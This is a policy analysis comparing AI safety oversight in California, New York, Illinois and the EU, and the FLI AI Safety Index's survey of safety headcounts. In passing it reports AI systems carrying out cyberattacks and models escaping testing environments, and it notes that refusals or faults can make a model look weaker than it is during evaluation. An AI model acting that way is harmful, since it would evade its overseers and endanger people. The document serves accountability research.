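### The audit that California dropped

The CalMatters summaries show that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its safety protocol (the draft's term for the framework) and sent the Attorney General a summary within 30 days of finishing. The public could not have requested that summary, because the draft exempted it from the public records law.

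The legislature removed the audit during the last rounds of amendment, but no reason appears in the summaries. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill, so pressure from companies is a likely but unproven explanation for this cut. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 the year before may also have mattered, since that bill had included annual outside audits. According to ARI, Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

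California has returned to audits since then, without making them compulsory. By mid-September 2026 Newsom had signed bills on independent audits, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) noted in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes two laws:

- SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors that companies may choose to hire. If someone later sues a company over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability.
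- AB 1405 makes anyone who audits AI systems join a state register from 2029 and meet standards of independence and reporting.

Neither requires a developer to have an audit. A company with nothing to hide may still want an audit as protection in court, but one that neglects its safety team can decline. On 18 September 2026, Newsom also told state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory verification and on auditors who would work inside the companies. They were due on 16 November, and Moses, writing that day, was still waiting for them to be published.

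### New York: no audit, but power to ask for more

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version, introduced as a bill by the New York State Senate (2026), uses the same thresholds for size and compute as SB 53 and almost the same list of topics for the framework. It requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. It has no audit requirement and no whistleblower section of its own.

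Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The registration form covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but not safety staff.

New York could still be the first of the three states to require companies to report a headcount. The RAISE Act allows the new office to consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore try to require figures on staff or testing time by regulation, without a new law. A company might challenge such a rule in court, but the Act's wording is broad and seems to cover staffing figures.

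The office may be too small to attempt this soon. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It will be able to grow because the act makes large developers pay its running costs. New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

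### Illinois: the first compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). The law closely follows California's, with one major addition, a requirement that every large developer hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls this the first such requirement in the United States.

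| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Compulsory audit | No | No | Every year |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Must disclose safety staff, budget, compute or testing time | No | No | No |

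The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets rules for the audit. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The company must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of anything it redacted, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

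The auditor's main task is to report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, which requires the company to follow its framework and bans false statements. If a company published a figure for its safety staff, an Illinois auditor would therefore have a reason to check it and a right to see the necessary records. The figure would then be close to the highest of the four levels of disclosure, the checked figure.

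If the company publishes no figure, the auditor has less evidence to check. The audit measures a company against its own framework, so, as under the Seoul commitments, a company with a modest plan can pass with a small team. However, the report must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The law firm Latham & Watkins expects auditors to ask whether these people have the "authority and resources" to do their work, but the word "resources" does not appear in the provision. An auditor who read the provision narrowly could confirm only that the company has a head of safety with the right to attend board meetings.

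Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety to do the audits, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. Accounting firms routinely count staff and trace budgets, so resources may be one of the easier things to audit. Judging whether the resources are sufficient would still require someone who understands the tests.

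Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Illinois officials also receive a redacted copy, and the act lets the company keep its redactions even when officials ask for access to the report. A company could argue that its safety budget or use of compute is a trade secret, and the auditor's finding on it might then never be disclosed to the public or the state. It would be harder to justify redacting a headcount.

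### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order aimed at stopping states from regulating AI. Little more than a week later, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless a court strikes them down or federal law displaces them. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

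Federal policy has been mixed. According to Latham & Watkins, Trump signed another order in June 2026, which set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. More states are considering similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks.

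That consensus does not yet extend to audits, and a federal law might not require them either. California and New York would accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule only for incident reports. Illinois would let a company follow federal rules instead of the state act, but only if those rules include outside audits at least as strict as its own. That condition would not bind Congress. If Congress passed a law modelled on SB 53 and barred states from requiring more, it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

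## The EU Code of Practice: resources reported to a regulator

SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, but under the EU Code of Practice, companies send most of the detail confidentially to a regulator, the AI Office. Their reports to the office must describe the resources they give to the people who test their models, which none of the three state laws requires.

### A voluntary way to meet a binding law

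The AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union, and Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models. These duties, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, include assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the models from cyberattack. Article 55 does not mention staff, money or compute.

The Code, which fills in the detail of the Act, is a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, according to the page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and later confirmed that companies could use it to show that they comply with the Act. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Breaking it is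 not automatically an offence either, because the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act.

The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model (in the Act's terms, the company that offers it). The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the provisions on resources, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

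The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier.

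Every company the chapter covers must assess four risks: attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. Companies therefore need resources for a broader range of safety work than under SB 53, which covers only catastrophes.

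### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's list had 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Many of the 21, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to matter.

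Meta refused to sign, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list of signatories either. Article 55 applies whether or not a company signs, and according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that they can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

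Meta presumably refused to sign the Code for reasons unrelated to resources, since the company's own framework already promises sufficient staff, money and compute.

### Who is responsible for the risks

In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people appropriate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. They must spread the responsibilities across five levels of the company, as suits its structure:

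- the board, or another independent body, in its supervisory role;
- senior executives;
- operational teams;
- internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit department, if the company has them;
- external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, if it uses them.

The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be good enough, with simpler versions for small and medium-sized companies.

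| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Giving the board assurance that it is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar |

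The third row matters most for resources. At Meta, the same executive supplies the safety resources and approves releases. In the Code's model arrangement, a second executive who isn't responsible for launching products would monitor the work and could tell the board that the testing team was too small. A signatory may still choose a different structure if it can show that responsibilities are clear.

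### Four kinds of resource and no number

Measure 8.2 of the Code deals with resources directly. Signatories must ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility for systemic risk. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", and must include:

1. human resources;
2. financial resources;
3. access to information and knowledge;
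4. computational resources.

All four resources are compulsory, because the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. A company that hired plenty of safety researchers but gave them no compute would be breaking its commitment. The company has to provide an appropriate amount of each resource, and its management has to oversee how it does so. The measure sets no headcount, budget, share of compute or unit of measurement, and the company doesn't have to record its own figures.

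Neither the Seoul commitments nor Meta's list of resources includes access to information. Providing it costs a company almost nothing, but a well-paid team can fail without it. Testers who don't know what data a model was trained on may not realise that the data included the answers to their test.

Measure 8.2 is a stronger commitment than the Seoul one, which a company can meet with a small team if its plan is modest. The Code requires resources that suit the risks and a plan that is at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A company would struggle to defend using four people and two tests for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, even if its plan called for nothing more.

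But someone still has to decide what is appropriate. The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, which leaves a company plenty of room to argue. The AI Office has one advantage over other outsiders, since it receives reports from several companies and can compare them. If four companies gave their biological testers a month and a fifth gave them a week, the fifth would need to justify the difference.

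### What testers must have

The Code is much more specific about the teams that evaluate models. An appendix sets out what these teams need when a company carries out a full risk assessment.

Team members should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code suggests three ways to show this: a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a relevant field. These are only examples, so a company could still argue that a team meeting none of them is qualified.

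The team must also have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version matters because trained refusals of dangerous requests may obscure what a model can do. The company must also give the team relevant information, such as earlier test results.

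Compute budgets must be large enough for long runs, several runs at once and repeated runs. Staffing must be "adequate", and the team needs engineers who can find software faults or refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. An evaluation that lacks these resources can easily produce a falsely reassuring result. The Code is therefore right to treat resources as part of the quality of a test, but again it gives no amounts.

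### The 20-day example

The same appendix contains the only figure for testing time. Teams must have time to design or adapt their evaluations, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. As an example, the Code suggests that "at least 20 business days" would suit most risks and evaluation methods.

The figure is an example, not a fixed minimum. It applies to "most" cases, and the right period depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. A company could reasonably argue that it needs only three days to repeat an automated test it has used on five earlier models. The lighter tests that companies run at intervals between full assessments don't have to follow the appendix.

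It's also unclear when the Code's 20 days start. They include designing the evaluation, which a team can do before the model exists, so a company might count two weeks of preparation and two weeks with the model. The Code doesn't require a gap between the end of testing and the release, although managers need time to consider a bad result.

Even so, the example is useful, because a company that gave its testers five days for a new and difficult evaluation would have to explain why it was an exception. Neither SB 53 nor the Seoul commitments contains a number that would require such an explanation.

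### Outside evaluators

Signatories must have both their own staff and independent outside evaluators test a model. The outside evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. They also need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. Under the same appendix, the company must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, so the 20-day example applies to them too. The company may rely on the evaluators' own assessment of whether their staffing is adequate.

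A company can go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through a full assessment or was on the market before the chapter came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk, so a new flagship should rarely qualify. The second is when the company searches early for evaluators and finds nobody qualified. The Code suggests, for example, a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

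After release, the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These requirements are probably the most valuable part of the chapter for the public, but evaluators who study how the model behaves can't see how many people the company employed to test it.

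### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text within five business days of its approval | A summary, if necessary |
| Report on each model | Full text by release, or up to 15 business days later | A summary, if necessary |
| Resources given to testers | A description in the model report | Nothing required |
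| Records of evaluations and key decisions | On request | Nothing required |

The framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for risk. A list of job titles would probably meet this requirement, so the AI Office may learn little about resources from it.

The Safety and Security Model Report is more revealing, because the company must describe "the access and other resources" it provided to its own evaluation teams and to outside evaluators. The appendix lists time, compute budgets and staffing among those resources, so a description that omitted them would be incomplete. But a company could still write that the team had "adequate time and compute" without giving a figure.

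The company can describe its outside evaluators' resources itself or arrange for the evaluators to send the information directly to the AI Office. Information from the evaluators is better evidence, since they have no obvious reason to hide that they were short of time. On the scale from a promise to a checked figure, their numbers are close to checked, while the company's are self-reported even if only a regulator sees them.

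The description covers only the people who evaluate models. A company doesn't have to report how many people build safeguards, secure its servers or study why models misbehave, or what it spends on that work. So even the AI Office doesn't routinely receive a company's safety headcount or budget.

The AI Office may also receive the information late. If it believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can release a model with an interim report and send the full one up to three weeks afterwards. The interim report must justify the decision to release and describe any important changes in the risks, but it does not have to describe the testers' resources.

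The public receives much less than the regulator. Signatories must publish summaries of the framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A model summary must describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but it need not mention resources. By contrast, SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework itself, with limited redactions.

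### An example: six days of outside testing

A signatory might release a new flagship model after giving its own biological-risk team 20 business days to evaluate it and an independent laboratory six. For the first two of those six days, the laboratory could use only a version that refused most of the relevant questions.

The public summary might read: "Our own staff and independent experts evaluated the model for biological risks before release." This would be true, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the laboratory had six or sixty days for the evaluation.

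The AI Office would learn about the six days and the problem with access from a properly completed model report. If the company's previous report showed that the laboratory had 15 days, officials would see that the time had fallen by more than half and could ask why. The company might have a good reason, such as that the laboratory was repeating a test it had already built. Officials could also ask for the computer logs that show when the laboratory's access began. Journalists who heard that a company had shortened its testing would have neither the report nor the logs, and would depend on someone inside the company being willing to talk.

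If the report instead described the laboratory's time as "adequate", the AI Office would know no more than the public until it asked a question.

### The powers behind the questions

The AI Office's formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand the documents a provider has to keep, and "any additional information" necessary to assess whether it complies. The AI Office could use this power to ask for a safety headcount or the dates of a testing period. A company that had signed the Code would find it hard to call such a question irrelevant, because it had promised appropriate resources. Meta, which didn't sign, could more easily object that Article 55 doesn't mention staffing, but the AI Office could reply that it can't judge a risk assessment without knowing who did it.

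Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The experts might find a dangerous ability that the company had missed, which would suggest that the company had not tested the model thoroughly. But the article gives no right to inspect payroll or budgets.

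The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. He gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for failures to supply information, but the official text sets the same maximum for all offences.

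One of those offences is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", intentionally or through negligence. This clearly covers an answer to a formal request, but it's less clear that it covers a model report, which a company sends under the Code without a request. If the AI Office wants reliable information about the testing period, it should therefore ask for the dates formally. A company's commitments under the Code are taken into account when fines are set, and Bertuzzi reported an expectation that signatories would face smaller ones.

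### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning AI products in sensitive uses such as recruitment, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

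The amendments did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the AI Office began enforcement on 2 August. Hill (2025) explained in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the AI Office could enforce the rules after one year for new models and after two years, in August 2027, for models already on the market when the duties began.

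### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office has used the power to demand information, and so far it seems to have gone no further. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, and has received information from them since 2025.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered security, how companies monitor their models after release, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how much access they give external evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the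 commissioner for technology, would not name the recipients.

Of these topics, only access for evaluators concerns resources directly. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the AI Office asked about headcounts, budgets or compute, though it may have done so without announcing it.

In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems carried out cyberattacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, added that the AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Virkkunen described much the same topics as in August, so these may have been the same requests. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Its questions included how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed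 their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it doesn't, the AI Office may struggle to get information about the staff and safeguards that protect unreleased models. The Code is clearer, because signatories agree to manage risks throughout development, including before release.

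### Confidential answers or public ones

There is a sound argument for confidential reporting. A company will be reluctant to publish its compute budget where rivals can read it, or to admit publicly that a test went badly. It may tell a regulator both, because the Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, as Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* shows. Companies can also give the regulator details of dangerous tests that nobody should publish.

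Outsiders can't tell whether the answers really are franker, because they can't read them. The AI Office reportedly found the two companies' voluntary disclosures inadequate, which is not very encouraging. Confidentiality removes one reason for being vague, but a company may have others, such as fear of a fine. Candour may therefore come from the formal question, which carries a penalty for a misleading answer.

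The main drawback of secrecy is that checking companies' reports depends entirely on the AI Office. In November, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that they want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. That would require staff, and the chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. Christoph calls the unit small for its task and cites a recommendation from Pour Demain for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts now advises the office but does not replace full-time inspectors.

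Publication would allow many more people to check a figure. Suppose a company reports that an outside laboratory had 20 days with a model when it had six. The laboratory's staff could see the error if the figure were public, but might never learn of the claim if it were confidential. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. Unlike SB 53's new protections, it isn't limited to safety staff, so a finance manager could use it to report a false safety budget, but only if the manager knew what figure the company had given.

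The case for secrecy is weakest for the number of testers and the days they had, because a rival could learn very little from them. The Code could require companies to publish those two figures and let them keep the rest confidential. Until it does, the AI Office could ask outside evaluators to report their access and time directly, as the Code already allows, and compare their answers with the company's.

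## The AI Safety Index: asking companies for headcounts

The AI Office can demand figures on safety staff but must protect the commercial secrets it receives. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, can't demand answers, but it publishes the ones it gets. Its AI Safety Index grades the leading developers twice a year. Before each edition, the institute surveys them and asks, among other things, how many people work on technical safety research.

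### How the institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute wants to make companies' safety practices visible and comparable, so that concern for their reputations offsets the pressure to put profit first. It published the first index in late 2024. The fourth, the Summer 2026 edition, came out in July 2026 and covers Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI). The institute chose these nine mainly for the strength of their models and their continued investment, and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

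Institute staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators. Each covers a specific practice or result, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance and accountability, and information sharing. For the Summer 2026 index, staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, most of it from the companies' own publications and the rest from press reports, benchmark scores and the survey.

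Seven outside experts then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers grade only domains that match their expertise and give each company one letter per domain. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer can base a grade for safety frameworks mostly on risk thresholds, and another mostly on who has the power to stop a release. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Individual reviewers' grades stay confidential.

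Anthropic came first in Summer 2026 with a C+ (2.66). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, Meta (1.32) a D+, and Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) a D-. The other three, xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33), failed. One passage in the institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but the C on the scorecard is consistent with the institute's scale, where a C+ requires 2.3.

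### The question about safety teams

The question covers teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", such as those that test models for dangerous abilities or study how models work internally. For each team, a company should give the name, the mission and the approximate number of technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), meaning researchers and research engineers. It should also distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing users from persuading a model to ignore its safeguards, from forward-looking research, such as building a deliberately misaligned model to study it. The company must count each person once, under their main team.

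The rule against double counting stops a company from listing the same 20 researchers under three projects. Separating product safety from forward-looking research is useful because product safety partly pays for itself and a company's total depends on which kinds of work it counts.

However, the question doesn't ask for the date of the count or the company's total research staff, so readers have to find that total elsewhere to work out safety's share. Counting people by their main team also doesn't fit well with FTEs. It leaves out the two days a week that a researcher on a product team might spend on safety, and it counts a safety team member in full even if they spend two days a week on products.

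Five of the nine companies returned the survey in Summer 2026, and the Future of Life Institute published their answers side by side. Only Z.ai gave a headcount, reporting a Safety Center with "10+" technical FTEs, all working on immediate product safety. OpenAI named the leaders of two groups and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic named four areas of work "and more", with links to their web pages. Meta named its teams and linked to a safety report on one of its models.

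Google DeepMind's entry is blank, as it was in the previous edition, and the institute's notes for reviewers list no safety team for the company. Google DeepMind probably skipped the question. The blank could also be a publishing mistake, because the table contains at least one mistake already. In the question just above, OpenAI's column repeats Google DeepMind's answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model.

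The Future of Life Institute asked the same question in both 2025 editions, published in July and December. The table combines those answers with the ones from Summer 2026.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the index | No survey | No survey |
| Anthropic | No survey | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| DeepSeek | No survey | No survey | No survey |
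| Google DeepMind | No survey | Blank | Blank |
| Meta | No survey | No survey | Teams, no number |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Not in the index | No survey |
| OpenAI | Teams, no number | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| xAI | 3 FTEs and 1 FTE | Blank | No survey |
| Z.ai | "Company confidential" | 20–30 FTEs | 10+ FTEs |

Over the three editions, companies had 24 opportunities to answer the survey. They returned 13 surveys, three of which included a headcount. The three companies with the best grades have never provided a headcount.

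### Reading the three numbers

Z.ai's reported safety headcount halved in about six months, but that probably doesn't show that its safety team did, because the company changed which teams it counted. In Winter 2025 it counted its evaluation, safety and post-training teams together, and in Summer 2026 it counted only its Safety Center. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and much of that work has little to do with safety. "10+" also has no upper limit, so it could mean 12 people or 30. A reader can't tell whether the company has more or fewer people working on safety than before.

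xAI's figures are more informative because they are so small. In Summer 2025 xAI reported three FTEs in a team called AI Safety Engineer and one in Product Safety. The first team did both forward-looking research and product work such as jailbreak prevention, so xAI had at most three FTEs on forward-looking research, and probably fewer. Four people can't test a frontier model thoroughly while also building its safeguards. The same edition gave xAI an F for risk assessment.

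Z.ai called its headcount confidential in Summer 2025 but disclosed one in the next edition, which suggests that keeping it secret had little value. xAI, by contrast, disclosed its four FTEs, then left the question blank, and later stopped returning the survey.

OpenAI gave other numbers in the Summer 2026 survey. It reported a $2 million budget for grants to outside researchers studying AI and mental health, and mentioned a plan by its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with resilience to AI as a core focus. Both figures make good publicity, but neither shows what OpenAI spends on its own safety teams. On the scale from a promise to a checked figure, OpenAI's answer about those teams is a description of arrangements, while the answers from xAI and Z.ai are published figures that nobody has checked.

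The survey also includes a question on the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had before release. The published table for Summer 2026 has two answers, both "more than two weeks". The next option up was "more than three weeks", so neither company seems to have given an outside evaluator as much time with the model as the 20 business days in the EU Code's example, though those days can include preparation. Because the question covers only the longest access, a company that gives one laboratory two weeks and the others two days looks as generous as one that gives them all two weeks.

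### How little a headcount affects the grade

None of the 37 indicators measures staff, money, compute or testing time. The institute puts the answers about safety teams in its notes on company culture, which is one of six elements of an indicator called risk governance. The institute borrowed this structure, which SaferAI developed. Risk governance is one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain, which is one of six domains. If a reviewer weighted everything equally, company culture, of which the safety team is only a part, would determine 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/6, or 1/144, of the overall score, which is at most 0.03 points on a scale of 4.3.

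Reviewers can give safety teams more weight than that, and some did in Summer 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got slightly higher grades for safety frameworks because they had dedicated safety teams. Both received a D-, while DeepSeek received an F. None of the three had a published framework. Z.ai gave a headcount and Alibaba Cloud didn't return the survey, so reviewers seem to have rewarded the existence of a team without much regard to its size.

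The Future of Life Institute (2025) has a separate indicator for the survey, but it records only whether a company responded. Google DeepMind can therefore get credit for responding without saying anything about its safety teams.

This weakens the pressure that the index is supposed to create. Journalists write about the grades, and *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) compared the Winter 2025 edition to a report card that companies wouldn't want to stick on the fridge. A small headcount could embarrass a company in the same way, but leaving the question blank does it almost no harm, so a company with a small safety team has a strong reason not to answer. Even a company with a large team has little reason to answer.

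The Future of Life Institute could change this by grading companies on whether they disclose headcounts, as it already does with whistleblowing policies. In July 2025 only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. A year later Anthropic had published its policy, and Google DeepMind and Meta had revealed some details of theirs. The index may not account for all of this change, because California's whistleblower rules took effect in the meantime. Still, an indicator for headcounts would be easy to add. Reviewers would only have to check whether the company had given a number and said whom it counted, not decide how many safety researchers are enough.

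### How reviewers judge investment without figures

For the Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute looked for indicators that would reveal differences in companies' "investments and priorities" and had enough public evidence to compare the companies. Safety headcounts would reveal such differences, but there is too little public evidence to compare them, so the institute had to use indicators that are related to resources but easier to observe.

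Reviewers and institute staff comment on investment anyway. In that edition, reviewers saw "a substantial investment" in the risk assessments of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One reviewer complained of "minimal overall investment" in outside evaluations across the industry. The institute also advised Meta to "significantly increase investment" in technical safety research. These comments are estimates based on visible signs, which can mislead.

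| Visible sign | Why it suggests resources | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Research takes staff and compute | A company can do safety work and keep it secret |
| Support for outside researchers | Grants and mentoring cost money and time | A generous donor may have a small team of its own |
| Outside testing before release | Staff must arrange access and respond to the results | A company may use outsiders because it has few testers |
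| Press reports | Journalists hear about departures and closed teams | Steady recruitment rarely makes the news |

Published research is probably the best of these signs, because a company can't produce a long series of technical papers without people to write them. The institute relies partly on AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks companies' safety research. The site's last update was in September 2025, so institute staff added later papers themselves. A list of papers can show that a company has a working research group, but not whether the group has 30 people or 150. It also leaves out most of the people who build safeguards or watch for misuse, since their work rarely produces a paper.

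Companies sometimes disclose how much they give to outside researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The money helps the field, but it is tiny compared with OpenAI's spending on compute, and it doesn't help outsiders estimate what OpenAI spends on its own safety research.

Outside testing before release is hard to interpret because its quality varies widely. Reviewers found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited their outside testers' independence by paying them. OpenAI also told the institute that outside tests finished only after many of the company's own teams had begun using the model. A company can list several respected laboratories in a system card without giving any of them much time to test or much influence over the release.

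Press reports can show that a team has shrunk, but they are a poor guide to whether it has recovered. In Summer 2025 the institute advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The institute didn't repeat that advice to OpenAI in either later edition. OpenAI may have rebuilt its teams, or the institute may have moved on to more urgent problems. OpenAI has never given the institute a headcount, so readers can't tell whether it followed the advice.

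### Does xAI have a safety team?

In Summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised xAI to build a substantial safety team because it had found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". This is the index's strongest claim about any company's safety staff. The more likely outsiders would be to notice such a team, the more the lack of evidence suggests that xAI doesn't have one.

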